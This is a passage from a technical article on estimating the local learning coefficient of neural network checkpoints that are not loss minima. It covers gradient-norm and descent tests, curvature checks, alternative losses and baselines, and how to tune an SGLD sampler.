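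In networks with normalisation layers, the regularised loss L_n + α|w|² may have no stationary point. These layers rescale their inputs to a standard size, so multiplying certain weights by a positive constant leaves the network's output unchanged. The gradient of L_n with respect to those weights is therefore perpendicular to them, while the gradient of α|w|² points along them. The two gradients can cancel only if both are zero, so Ahn and colleagues conclude that the regularised loss has no stationary point unless those weights are all zero. Practical networks add a small constant ε to the normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. This restores some stationary points, but their sharpness is of order 1/ε, far too high for gradient descent to settle there. The unregularised loss may still have minima, but SGD with weight decay does not minimise that loss.

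With cross-entropy, the gradient norm can go to zero even though no minimum exists at any finite weight. This can happen when the network classifies every training example correctly. Scaling up the outputs then makes every correct answer more confident and always lowers the loss, which approaches zero without reaching it. For example, with one weight w and the loss log(1 + e^(−w)), both the loss and the size of the gradient are about 0.000045 at w = 10, and both keep shrinking as w grows.

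Even an exact minimum of L_n is generally not a minimum of L, because the network has also fitted chance features of its training sample. For example, scaling up an overfitted classifier's outputs lowers its training loss, but scaling them down often lowers its population loss, because the classifier is too confident about new examples that it gets wrong. Since the estimator uses only L_n, this mismatch doesn't make the estimate negative and can easily go unnoticed.

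### Measured gradient norms

Zhang and colleagues found that the loss can level off while the gradient does not vanish. With the standard ImageNet schedule, which cuts the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs, the loss stabilised within each phase and the gradient norm stayed roughly the same. When they held the learning rate constant for 300 epochs, the loss did not clearly improve after about epoch 50, and the gradient norm did not fall. A four-layer Transformer-XL language model on WikiText-103 behaved the same way. On CIFAR-10, which a ResNet can fit almost perfectly, the gradient norm did go to zero.

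Tran and colleagues found a similar split. They computed gradients over all the training data for the image tasks and over batches of 100,000 for the language models.

| Model and data | Large-batch gradient norm during training |
|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Fell, with both SGD and AdamW |
| BERT (110 million weights), C4 text | Fell with AdamW |
| GPT-2 (124 million weights), Pile text | Hardly fell |
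| ResNet18, ImageNet | Rose |

AdamW is the variant of SGD that most language model developers use. It scales each weight's step separately and applies weight decay outside that scaling. In the GPT-2 and ImageNet runs, the loss was still falling steadily, so a gradient norm that fails to fall doesn't mean training has stalled.

More recent figures for language models come mainly from minibatches, and they are harder to interpret. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a language model with 120 million weights on 200 billion tokens (word pieces) and saw the gradient norm more than double towards the end. He traces the rise to weight decay. In a layer followed by normalisation, decay shortens the weight vector, and each gradient step, being perpendicular to it, lengthens it. The two effects balance when

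|g|/|w| = √(2κ/η)

where g is the minibatch gradient, κ the weight decay coefficient and η the learning rate. With κ = 0.0001 and η = 0.1 the ratio is 0.045. As the schedule takes η towards zero, the ratio climbs. When Defazio reduced the weight decay in step with the learning rate, most of the rise disappeared and the loss ended lower. A rising gradient norm in a training log is therefore poor evidence that the weights are moving away from a minimum.

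*OPEN-1B* (2026), the record of a language model training run, reports a median gradient norm of 0.129 over 80,957 steps, or 0.128 excluding the first 1,300. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026), a speculative preprint, reports norms between 20 and 89 on held-out text for several Pythia models. We can't tell from these norms which model is closer to a minimum, because the gradient norm depends on the scale of the weights. In a layer followed by normalisation, multiplying the weights by ten divides their gradient by ten without changing the network's outputs.

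### The full-batch gradient norm

The first test is to compute the gradient of L_n at the checkpoint over the whole dataset or a very large sample. This must be the loss the sampler will use, without the weight decay term and with dropout and data augmentation switched off. If the gradient is close to −2αw, the checkpoint is near a stationary point of the regularised loss, and weight decay explains the slope.

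Small batches overstate the norm badly. For a random batch of m examples,

E|g_m|² ≈ |∇L_n|² + s²/m

where s² is the total variance of a single example's gradient. Zhang and colleagues estimated the norm at one ImageNet checkpoint from samples of increasing size, up to 163,840 images. The estimates fell from 2.68 to 0.70, and they fit this formula with a full-batch norm of about 0.69 and s² ≈ 2,200. Two batch sizes are enough to solve for both unknowns. Alternatively, one can take the inner product of the gradients from two separate batches, which equals |∇L_n|² on average because the noise in the two is independent.

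The fitted variance also gives a rough estimate of the noise floor. With a batch size of 256, a learning rate of 0.01 and no momentum, the formula η/4 · s²/m gives an excess loss of about 0.02. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so nβ ≈ 91,000 and the shift in λ̂ would be nearly −2,000. These figures are rough because the formula assumes a quadratic loss and noise that doesn't depend on the weights.

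A gradient norm gives only a lower limit on the excess loss. If the nearby curvature never exceeds h_max, a gradient step of size 1/h_max lowers the loss by at least |g|²/(2h_max). That ImageNet checkpoint has a gradient norm of 0.70. If its sharpness is about 3,000, near the top of the widely varying estimates by Zhang and colleagues, the excess loss is at least 0.00008 and the estimate shifts by at least 7. If the same gradient lay along a direction of curvature 1, the excess loss would be 0.245 and the shift about 22,000. A large gradient norm proves that the checkpoint isn't a minimum, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is slightly wrong or useless.

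A small gradient norm does not prove that a checkpoint is near a minimum either. *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions* (Frye, 2020) tested search algorithms on a deep linear autoencoder, whose stationary points are known exactly. Stopping the search at a cutoff above 10⁻¹⁰ did not guarantee the right loss or the right number of downward-curving directions. Such cutoffs usually apply to the squared gradient norm, which is about 0.49 for the ImageNet checkpoint. An LLC estimate needs less precision than Frye's searches, but 0.49 is still far above that cutoff.

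### Further descent

A better test is to measure the excess loss directly, by training a copy of the checkpoint on L_n alone with a much smaller learning rate and large batches, then comparing the full-data loss before and after. The drop is a lower bound on the excess loss, since the descent may not have finished. Zhang and colleagues give some theoretical support for this test by showing that if SGD's average loss has stopped changing but the weights it visits are not stationary points, a small enough learning rate lowers the expected loss at the next step.

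The theorem covers only one step, and a long descent can end in a different region. Tran and colleagues found that a proxy for the sharpness tended to rise when the schedule lowered the learning rate, so the weights may move into a narrower region than the one around the checkpoint. The distance travelled is worth recording along with the loss, because if the descent goes much farther than the sampler would, the minimum it finds isn't the one the estimate would describe.

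Both losses must be computed at fixed weights. Training logs usually average the minibatch losses over an epoch while the weights are changing. Zhang and colleagues found that this average was much smoother than the loss of the weights at the end of each epoch. A checkpoint's loss can therefore be noticeably above or below the logged curve.

The most relevant version of this test uses the sampler with its noise switched off. The SGLD update is then ordinary gradient descent with an added pull towards w*, and the learning rate is nβ/2 times the sampler's step size. The test runs this descent on the full dataset, or on large batches, with the planned γ and number of steps. The descent moves towards the centre of the localised posterior, and for a quadratic loss, nβ times the total drop in loss is exactly the slope term in λ̂. If the planned chain is too short to reach the centre, a noise-free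 run of the same length shows how much the slope will affect the chain.

For a classifier that fits its training set almost perfectly, the training loss can serve as an upper bound on the excess loss, with no need to run the descent, because cross-entropy on labelled examples is never negative. With 50,000 examples and a training loss of 0.0002, the slope can lower the estimate by at most about 0.9. The bound also holds when there is no finite minimum and the descent would never level off.

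### Negative curvature

Neither of these tests rules out a saddle, where the gradient is zero and which descent can take a long time to leave. The third test is to look for the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian. Power iteration and the Lanczos method can find it using Hessian-vector products, each of which takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient.

Negative eigenvalues seem to be normal in trained networks. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) finds them halfway through training and at the end, in both the ordinary Hessian and a preconditioned version rescaled to account for the optimiser's step sizes. In the preconditioned version, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at batch size 64 and much larger at 1,024. Standard SGLD moves through the unscaled weights, so the ordinary Hessian is the relevant one for that sampler.

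*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports extremely large negative eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights, measured on WikiText-2. The paper interprets them as a sign that the model has not memorised this text, but calls the plot only indicative because the model's training data is unknown. This caution is justified, since there is no reason to expect a model to be at a minimum for data it wasn't trained on. The curvature test should therefore use the same data as the LLC estimate. The sample should also be large, because the lowest eigenvalue from a small sample is too negative on average.

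The effect of the most negative curvature h depends on nβ|h|, which must stay below γ. When nβ|h| is a tenth of γ, that direction contributes −0.06 to the estimated learning coefficient, which is harmless alone but a problem if there are thousands of such directions.

Frye describes another problem case, the gradient-flat point, where the gradient is nonzero but lies entirely along directions in which the Hessian is zero. To second order, the loss is therefore linear along the gradient. Search methods that use the Hessian stall at such points, and Frye argues that some well-known studies of stationary points had found gradient-flat points instead. This is the worst kind of slope for the LLC estimator, because only the pull γ limits how far the samples drift. Finding no negative curvature is therefore reassuring only if the gradient is also small.

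### Held-out data

The last test repeats the others on data the network hasn't seen. The inner product of the gradients from two held-out batches estimates the squared norm of the population loss gradient. The descent test should run descent on one part of the held-out data and measure the loss on another, because otherwise the drop in loss includes whatever the network gains by fitting the new sample.

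If the training gradient is close to zero and the held-out gradient isn't, the checkpoint is near a minimum of L_n but not at a minimum of L. For classifiers, a quick check is to multiply all logits by one constant, chosen to give the lowest held-out loss. Rescaling the final linear layer has the same effect, so the improvement is a lower bound on the excess population loss. An improvement of 0.05 would lower a learning coefficient estimate made on 50,000 held-out examples by at least 230, if the sampler reached the lower loss.

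In applications, Lau and colleagues use the empirical loss to choose the point and then estimate the LLC there with the same data. They write that this loses something, but that they saw no adverse effects in their experiments. That is useful evidence for their setups, but it doesn't settle whether reusing the data causes problems for a heavily overfitted network.

### When a checkpoint is close enough

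The excess loss becomes meaningful when multiplied by nβ. In the table below, β is 1/log n, the pull is weak, and the loss is in nats (cross-entropy with natural logarithms).

| n | nβ | Shift for 0.1 nats | Shift for 0.01 nats | Shift for 0.001 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4,621 | −462 | −46 | −4.6 |
| 10⁶ | 72,382 | −7,238 | −724 | −72 |
| 10⁹ | 48 million | −4.8 million | −480,000 | −48,000 |

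The shift has to be small compared with λ̂, so no single tolerance works for every network. A reasonable working rule is to keep the shift below 5% of λ̂. For λ̂ around 100, this allows an excess loss of about 0.001 nats with 50,000 examples and 0.00007 with a million. Reducing the shift much further improves the estimate little, since the choice of training examples already adds an error of up to about 2 when λ is 100. An excess loss of about 0.0005 nats with 50,000 examples, or 0.00003 with a million, causes a shift of about 2.

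Comparisons between checkpoints need a separate check, since a trend in λ̂ across training is believable only if the slope terms, measured at each checkpoint, are small compared with the trend. For example, if two checkpoints give estimates of 120 and 150 at n = 50,000, and the first has 0.0065 nats more excess loss than the second, the difference in excess loss accounts for the whole difference between the estimates.

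A checkpoint can meet the 5% rule without being an exact minimum. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* points out that Lau and colleagues recovered the true learning coefficient both at weights they had constructed to be minima and at weights that SGD had found, which may not have been minima even of L_n. An image classifier that fits its 50,000 training examples almost perfectly has a good chance of meeting the rule. A language model trained for a single pass through its text probably won't meet it at β = 1/log n. With a billion tokens and λ̂ = 100, the allowed excess loss would be about 0.0000001 nats.

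## Ways to make the checkpoint a minimum

If the tests show that a checkpoint is too far from a minimum, we can move the base point, change the loss or the baseline, or stop the sampler from moving downhill. Each change gives the estimate a clearer meaning, but the estimate no longer describes the population loss at the saved weights.

### Using the empirical loss in place of the population loss

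In almost every published estimate, researchers already use a minimum ŵ of the empirical loss L_n in place of a minimum of L, and they use the same n examples to find ŵ and to sample around it.

In a regular model that can represent the truth, using the data twice in this way does not bias the estimate. The samples form a Gaussian around ŵ, and each of the d directions contributes 1/2, which gives the correct value, d/2. With the true parameter as the base point, the estimate averages (d/2)(1 − β), the 7% shortfall at a million examples mentioned earlier. Sampling on a second set of n examples while keeping ŵ as the base point makes the estimate about 14% too low, because noise from both datasets puts the loss at ŵ above the new minimum by d/n on average.

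In a singular model, L_n and L can have different learning coefficients at nearly the same point. Suppose a network computes w²·x, the inputs have mean square 1, and y is noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The population loss is w⁴/2 plus a constant, so λ = 1/4 at w = 0. With a million examples, the noise shifts the best-fitting slope from 0 to a small number c, typically about 0.001 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, and L_n becomes (w² − c)²/2 plus a constant. For either sign of c, L_n is quadratic near its minima, so its exact coefficient there is 1/2, twice the correct value.

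The estimator does much better than that because its samples spread well beyond the scale of the noise. At β = 1/log n, with a negligible pull, the estimate for c = 0.001 is 0.21 at the fitted point and would be 0.17 at the true parameter. For c = −0.001, it is 0.31 at the fitted point and would be the same at the true parameter. The estimate here depends more on the random draw of the training sample than on which of the two base points is used.

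A high temperature can't help when the dataset is too small to constrain some directions. In a linear regression with 1,000 weights and 100 examples, the population loss has λ = 500, but L_n is perfectly flat in 900 directions and has λ = 50. An estimate made with those 100 examples can't exceed 50, and it will look stable.

The earlier evidence that reusing the data does no harm comes from deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights, which Lau and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps of SGD. They generated the labels from the true network without adding noise, so the true weights were already a minimum of L_n, and the test could not have revealed a bias caused by fitting noise.

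### Training on to a nearby minimum

The most direct remedy is to continue the descent test from the checkpoint, with a small learning rate and large batches, and use the point it reaches as the new base point. That point is a minimum of L_n up to the accuracy of the descent, and the estimate has its usual meaning there, but it describes a different network from the one saved in training.

How much this matters depends on how far the descent went. The drop in loss and the distance travelled are worth recording, and so is the change in outputs, which can be measured, for example, by counting the inputs that the networks before and after descent classify differently. The estimate is a reasonable stand-in for the checkpoint if the outputs barely changed, but if they changed a lot, it describes a different network from the one being studied.

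The descent should stop as soon as the remaining excess loss meets the 5% rule from the previous section. A learning rate of 0.1 removes 99% of the distance to the minimum in 44 steps along a direction of curvature 1. The descent is about ten thousand times slower along a direction of curvature 0.0001, but a displacement of 1 in that direction lowers the estimate by only 0.23 with 50,000 examples and 3.6 with a million.

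For a series of checkpoints, this method can hide how λ̂ changes during training. If all the checkpoints lie in the same basin, they descend to the same minimum and give the same estimate, so a plot of λ̂ against training time is flat. If the plot isn't flat, either the descents ended in different basins or some stopped too early, and the recorded losses should show which.

### Adding weight decay to the sampled loss

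When weight decay explains the slope, the checkpoint may be close to a minimum of L_n + α|w|². We can then add the same penalty to the localised posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·(L_n(w) + α|w|²) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²)

The samples now centre on the checkpoint and don't slide downhill on L_n. What the estimate measures depends on which loss we average.

If we average L_n + α|w|², every direction has a curvature of at least 2α, including directions that have no effect on the outputs. With α = 0.00025 (the common weight decay coefficient of 0.0005), 50,000 examples and γ = 1, each perfectly flat direction adds 0.35 to the estimate, so a million of them add about 350,000. The two-weight network a·b·x from the first section shows the same effect in the exact coefficient. If the true relation is y = 6x, λ is 1/2 everywhere on the curve ab = 6. With weight decay, the penalised loss is lowest at one point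 on each branch of the curve, where a and b are equal, and rises in both directions from there. The coefficient at that point is 1, the value for a regular model with two weights.

It is better to sample with the penalty but average L_n alone. For a quadratic loss with curvatures h_i, the slope term disappears and the estimate is

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i / (nβ(h_i + 2α) + γ)

Flat directions again contribute nothing. In the two-weight network, the samples move along the curve, where L_n hardly changes, and the estimate is close to 1/2. But the penalty makes the estimate somewhat less sensitive to small curvatures. With the settings above, a direction needs a curvature of 0.00072 to contribute half its full amount, compared with 0.00022 without the penalty.

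Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 with explicit regularisation, varying α from 0 to 0.1, but sampled from the cross-entropy alone, without the penalty. A checkpoint trained with α above 0 would therefore sit on a slope of the sampled loss even if training had converged. They report lower estimates under stronger regularisation. Some of this trend may come from the slope, which also lowers the estimates as α increases, unless the weights shrink enough to offset the increase.

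The penalty has to match the optimiser. AdamW applies weight decay outside its per-weight scaling, so where it converges, each component of the gradient of L_n is proportional to the corresponding weight times that weight's scale. Cancelling this gradient requires a separate penalty strength for each weight instead of a single α. In networks with normalisation layers, the penalised loss may have no stationary point, in which case this method can't work.

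### Subtracting a different baseline

On a slope, the checkpoint's own loss is too high a baseline, so we could keep the samples and subtract something lower.

Using the lowest loss that the chain reaches as the baseline takes no extra computation, but it underestimates λ in a high-dimensional basin because the samples stay far above the minimum. Suppose λ = 100 and all the directions that matter are well curved. Measured in units of 1/(nβ), the samples' excess loss averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of 1,000 independent samples is about 71, so subtracting it from the average gives an estimate of about 29. This estimate mostly reflects how much the loss fluctuates and how long the chain was.

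Minibatch losses make this worse. Lau and colleagues reuse the minibatch losses that the sampler computes anyway. This works well for an average but not for a minimum, because the lowest value is likely to come from an easy batch. With 50,000 examples and batch losses that vary by 0.01, the lowest of 1,000 would be about 150 units below the average, and nearly all of that gap would be noise.

The loss at the end of a noise-free descent is a better baseline. When the pull is weak, subtracting this loss gives the same estimate as moving the base point, because the samples settle around the minimum either way. When the pull is strong, the samples stay near the checkpoint, and the estimate includes part of the checkpoint's excess loss as if it were complexity. In the earlier example with one direction of curvature 1 and a gradient of 0.01, subtracting the loss at the minimum changes the estimate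 at γ = 10⁵ from −2.19 to 1.43, while the correct value is 0.5.

Two estimators need no baseline. Watanabe showed that λ can be estimated from the average loss at two inverse temperatures, because the unknown minimum loss cancels in the difference:

λ ≈ (E₁[nL_n] − E₂[nL_n]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂)

where E₁ and E₂ are the averages at β₁ and β₂. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, let the two temperatures approach each other and arrived at an estimator that needs only one:

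λ ≈ β²·Var[nL_n]

Imai tested the variance estimator and the two-temperature estimator on a mixture of two normal distributions with a known λ of 0.75, using 1,000 simulated datasets for each sample size. With 1,000 examples per dataset, the variance estimator averaged 0.764 with a standard deviation of 0.139. The two-temperature estimator averaged 0.777 with almost the same spread when one inverse temperature was twice the other. When the two inverse temperatures differed by only 10%, the standard deviation rose to 0.887, because the estimator then divides a small, noisy difference by another small number. Imai also tried a shortcut that reweights the samples from one run to imitate the second temperature, but its estimates averaged 1.026, more than a third too high.

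These tests sampled the whole posterior of a three-parameter model, with no pull and no slope. On a slope, both estimators still need the chain to descend to the bottom of the basin and settle there, so they describe the same minimum that further training would reach. A chain that is still drifting inflates the variance. If the loss falls steadily by 0.001 over the run, with a million examples at β = 1/log n, the drift alone adds about 440 to the variance estimate. A baseline-free estimate from an unsettled chain is therefore too high and never negative, so the problem is easy to miss.

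Another approach keeps the baseline and discards chains that fall below it. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports running 10 chains at each critical point of a small network and discarding any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the critical point's loss. Some chains had dropped from a high-loss critical point into a different, lower-loss configuration because the step size was badly chosen. At a true local minimum, this filter removes chains that have escaped. On a slope, the remaining chains are those that haven't yet moved downhill, so the filter produces a positive estimate without bringing the checkpoint closer to a minimum.

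### Own-output loss

All the methods so far look for a minimum near the checkpoint. We can also choose a loss that has its minimum exactly at the checkpoint. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed comparing the network with itself. For a network f that predicts numbers, their loss is

L_own(w) = (1/n) Σ |f_w(x_i) − f_w*(x_i)|²

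They call it the behavioral loss. It is the average squared distance between the outputs at w and the outputs at the checkpoint w*. For a classifier or language model, they suggest the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much worse the predictions at w are than those at w* when the labels really do come from the network at w*:

L_own(w) = (1/n) Σ KL(p(·|x_i, w*) ‖ p(·|x_i, w))

Both versions are zero at w* and never negative, so w* is a global minimum however steep the task loss is there. Since the reference loss is zero, the estimate is nβ·E[L_own].

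Bushnaq and colleagues wanted this for two reasons. They were trying to work out the internal algorithms of trained networks, which are often not at a minimum of their training loss. They also wanted to count only the weight changes that leave the network's function unchanged, and the task loss can't isolate these because two networks can have the same average loss and still make different predictions.

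Close to w*, the KL version is approximately quadratic:

L_own(w* + x) ≈ ½ xᵀFx

where F is the Fisher information matrix from the first section, averaged over the n inputs. For squared error with unit noise, F is the average, over inputs and summed over outputs, of the gradient of each output multiplied by itself as an outer product. The squared-error loss as written above is exactly twice the corresponding KL divergence. This factor doesn't change λ, but it acts like a doubling of nβ and can change the estimate for weakly curved directions.

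For the usual squared-error and cross-entropy losses, the Hessian of the task loss is the Fisher matrix F plus a second term that combines the network's errors with the curvature of its outputs. F has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative curvature in the task loss comes from the second term. Own-output loss removes both the slope and the second term, so it makes the checkpoint a minimum whether the task loss has a saddle or a slope there.

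The result is a true learning coefficient for a hypothetical task in which the checkpoint itself generated the labels. The network can represent this task perfectly, so the technical conditions that Lau and colleagues call unclear for real data hold automatically. Because the real labels aren't used, the own-output coefficient doesn't measure how well the network does its job. Even a randomly initialised network has a well-defined one. The coefficient also doesn't belong in the free energy formula for the real data, so we can't use it to determine which of two solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer.

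If w* already reproduces the true distribution, the KL version and the excess task loss are the same function, up to the difference between n examples and the full population. Otherwise their coefficients can differ. For example, a network with one weight w could ignore its input and output the point (cos w, sin w) on the unit circle, with the target always at the origin. Every output is at distance 1 from the target, so the task loss is constant, the volume of low-loss weights doesn't shrink as the loss threshold falls, and λ = 0. The own-output loss is 2 − 2cos(w − w*), which is about (w − w*)² near the checkpoint, so its coefficient is 1/2. The coefficients differ because nearby weights give different functions with the same task loss.

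Watanabe's theory excludes this network because it requires all optimal weights to give the same distribution. Adding noise shows why. Suppose a million noisy targets with unit variance average to a point 0.001 away from the origin. L_n is then slightly lower on the side of the circle nearest that point. With γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, the task-loss estimate at the lowest point is 0.49 rather than 0. A quarter of the way round the circle, where the population loss is the same, the estimate is about −72.

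The own-output coefficient can be lower than the task coefficient. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is always equal or higher, because matching every output is a stricter requirement than matching the average loss. But suppose a network's output is w² and its target is always −1. The task loss (w² + 1)² exceeds its minimum by 2w² + w⁴, so λ = 1/2 at w = 0. The own-output loss there is w⁴, with a coefficient of 1/4. Their argument compares the weights that have exactly zero excess loss, and here w = 0 is the only such weight for both losses, but the coefficient depends on how quickly each loss rises around it. If the target is +1 instead, w = 0 becomes a local maximum of the task loss, and the own-output coefficient is still 1/4.

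Own-output loss doesn't remove the need to choose a scale. Bushnaq and colleagues want to ignore small differences between functions, so they define a coefficient at a finite loss tolerance ε:

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε

They call 2λ(ε) the effective parameter count. They leave the choice of ε as an open problem but suggest, for example, the size of the variation between networks trained from different random seeds. They illustrate this with the loss c²w² + w⁴, which for c = 0.1 is the loss used earlier to compare values of nβ. The two terms are equal at w = c, so the quadratic term dominates when ε is below about c⁴. The paper incorrectly gives this threshold as c^(1/4). For c = 0.1, the correct threshold is about 0.0001, not 0.56.

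The pull can still spoil the estimate. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used the KL version on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model with 14 billion weights. He was studying why fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general. He restricted the sampler to eight directions in weight space that such fine-tuning uses. Measured without a sampler, the loss along these directions grows almost exactly quadratically (with an exponent of 2.001), so they are regular and should give λ = 4. The sampler instead estimated λ as 0.00057 for these directions and 0.000057 for eight random ones.

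Nadaf attributes this to the pull, which overwhelmed the very small curvatures. He therefore treats only the ratio between the two estimates, 9.9, as informative. Even that ratio is uncertain. Under a strong pull, the estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, so the ratio should be about 6.9, the ratio of the sums he measured directly. The sampler ran only two chains of 50 steps, Nadaf calculated the two estimates in different ways, and a change in numerical precision altered the estimate for the random directions by a factor of about five. Own-output loss makes every estimate positive, so such problems can't show up as a negative estimate. The best check is to compare the estimate with a known value, as Nadaf did with the eight regular directions.

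### Sampling only across the slope

The last method keeps the checkpoint w* and the task loss, but removes from every sampler step its component along g, the gradient at w*. The chain then stays in the hyperplane through w* perpendicular to g, and the loss restricted to that hyperplane has zero slope at w*. Participants in a 2023 hackathon project used this method to estimate learning coefficients during the training of small networks on modular addition.

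This works well for a quadratic basin that curves upwards in every direction. The slope term vanishes, and removing one direction lowers the curvature term by at most 1/2. In the earlier example with 1,000 directions of curvature 1 and an excess loss of 0.005, the correct value is 500. The restricted estimate is 499.5, while the ordinary estimate is about 138.

The gradient has to be computed on the full dataset. At the ImageNet checkpoint that Zhang and colleagues measured, the gradient of a random batch of 256 images is mostly noise, so removing its direction would remove only about 5% of the squared slope.

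The restricted loss has a stationary point at w*, but not necessarily a minimum. For example, take the two-weight network a·b·x with loss (ab − 6)²/2. When a = b, the gradient points along the diagonal, so the sampler may only raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount, which lowers ab. At a = b = 2, ab is 4, so this movement takes it further from 6, the loss rises, and the estimate is about 1/2. At a = b = 3, ab is 9, so the same movement brings it closer to 6 and the loss falls. This checkpoint is a local maximum of the restricted loss, with an excess loss of 4.5, and the estimate with a million examples is about −326,000.

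The result also depends on the coordinates. Multiplying the weights by constants doesn't move the hyperplane, but a nonlinear change does. If we write the same network with a = e^p and b = e^q, the allowed movement raises p and lowers q by the same amount. This keeps ab constant, so the restricted loss is flat and the estimate is 0 at both checkpoints. At a minimum, the LLC would be the same in either set of coordinates. On a slope, the curvature of the restricted loss depends on how we parameterise the network, so restricted estimates are only comparable between checkpoints of the same architecture. The estimate of 1/2 at a = b = 2 happens to equal the coefficient on the curve ab = 6, but the two reflect curvature in different directions. At the minimum the loss curves along the diagonal, where the restricted sampler can't move. The restricted estimate reflects curvature across the diagonal,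 which exists only because the network's output is still wrong.

### Which method to use

If the excess loss shifts the estimate by only a few per cent, it is better to leave the checkpoint alone. If the shift is larger and the checkpoint comes from the end of training, a short descent is usually the simplest choice, or the matching penalty if weight decay explains the slope. For a checkpoint from the middle of training, only own-output loss guarantees that the saved weights are a minimum. It is therefore the safest choice for studying how freely the weights can vary without changing the network's function, but it is the wrong choice for questions about the task.

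| Method | What the estimate describes | Where it fails | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical loss at its own minimum | Degeneracy of L_n near a fitted point | Too few examples, or heavy fitting of noise | Size of the dataset, loss on held-out data |
| Further training | The minimum that the descent reaches | Long descents, and comparisons within one basin | Drop in loss, distance, change in outputs |
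| Weight decay in the sampled loss | Degeneracy of L_n near the minimum that weight decay selects | Normalisation layers, or a penalty that doesn't match the optimiser | α, and which loss was averaged |
| Loss at the end of a descent as baseline | The nearby minimum, if the pull is weak | Strong pull | Both baselines and γ |
| Two temperatures, or the variance of the loss | The bottom of the basin where the chain settles | Drifting chains, noisy minibatch losses | Loss over the course of each chain |
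| Own-output loss | Freedom to change the weights without changing the outputs | Questions about the task, or a strong pull | Version of the loss, n, β and γ |
| Sampling across the slope | Curvature of the task loss perpendicular to the gradient | Negative curvature, or comparisons across parameterisations | Batch size used for the gradient, number of negative estimates |

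## Running the sampler and checking it against known values

Every method in the previous section ends with a chain of sampling steps, which adds its own errors. The estimate is too low if the step size is too small or the chain is too short, and too high if the step size is too large. A slope also lowers the estimate, so a badly tuned chain can produce an error that looks like the effect of a slope or masks it.

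### Choosing the settings

The inverse temperature β and the pull γ come first, because they define the distribution and every other setting depends on them. Along a direction of curvature h, the samples should have a variance of 1/P, where P = nβh + γ. For a quadratic loss, the variance that SGLD actually reaches with step size η is

1 / (P·(1 − ηP/4))

At ηP = 0.1, the direction's contribution to the estimate is 2.6% too high. At ηP = 2 it is twice the correct value, and at ηP = 4 the chain diverges, so the stiffest direction limits the step size.

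Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting. They tune it using the acceptance probability from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a sampler that uses the gradient over the whole dataset. MALA computes this probability for each proposed step and uses it to accept or reject the step. The probability is low when the step is too large for the local shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues compute it on about one step in twenty and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95, but they never reject steps.

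Their instructions mistakenly recommend increasing the step size if the average acceptance probability falls below this range and considering a decrease if it is above. By their own explanation, a low acceptance probability means large numerical errors, which an overly large step size causes. The correct rule is to decrease the step size when acceptance is low and increase it when acceptance is high and the chain is wasting steps.

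For a quadratic basin with 1,000 equally curved directions, a settled chain at ηP = 0.1 has an average acceptance of about 0.91. At ηP = 0.3, acceptance is about 0.72 and the estimate is 8% too high. Following the printed advice and raising the step size until ηP = 1 would give an acceptance of about 0.54 and an estimate a third too high. Acceptance doesn't fall below 0.5 here because a chain that never rejects a step settles into a distribution that is too wide, where its steps go inwards as often as outwards.

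Lau and colleagues' formula for the MALA proposal defines the step size differently from their sampler, so the sampler's η has to be halved before it goes into the formula. The log-density in the formula should be −nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|², but their text omits the first minus sign and the second term, which pulls w toward w*.

Acceptance computed on a single minibatch doesn't detect the noise from choosing minibatches. If one example's gradient along a direction has variance σ², batches of m examples add noise to each step, and the ratio of its variance to that of the noise SGLD adds on purpose is

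η·(nβ)²·σ² / (4m)

At a minimum where the model's predicted probabilities match the data, σ² equals the curvature h, so the ratio is about ηP·nβ/(4m). With a million examples, β = 1/log n, m = 500 and ηP = 0.1, the ratio is 3.6, which makes the direction's contribution more than four times too large. Reducing the ratio to 5% requires either a batch of about 36,000 or a step size 72 times smaller. At nβ = 21.7 and m = 100, the ratio is only 0.5%, which is a large part of why a lower nβ makes sampling much easier. If doubling the batch size lowers the estimate, minibatch noise was inflating it.

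The chain length needed depends on the flattest directions that should count toward the estimate. In a chain started at w*, a direction with inverse variance P reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−ηPt) of its full contribution after t steps. The table lists some of the settings that Lau and colleagues used. The last column gives the curvature at which a direction reaches 63% of its full contribution by the end of the chain, calculated from this formula assuming β = 1/log n.

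| Network | Step size | Steps | γ | Curvature that reaches 63% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, about 1,000 weights | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 1 | 0.023 |
| Deep linear, about 100 million weights | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 | 0.014 |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Two-hidden-layer network on MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 400 | 100 | 0.028 |

If the loss is close to quadratic, the ResNet18 chains mostly measure directions with curvatures above about 0.36. A direction of curvature 0.01 contributes about 0.014 to the estimate instead of 0.49. Estimates made with identical settings may still be comparable, but their size depends on the chain length as well as the network.

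### Reading the loss trace

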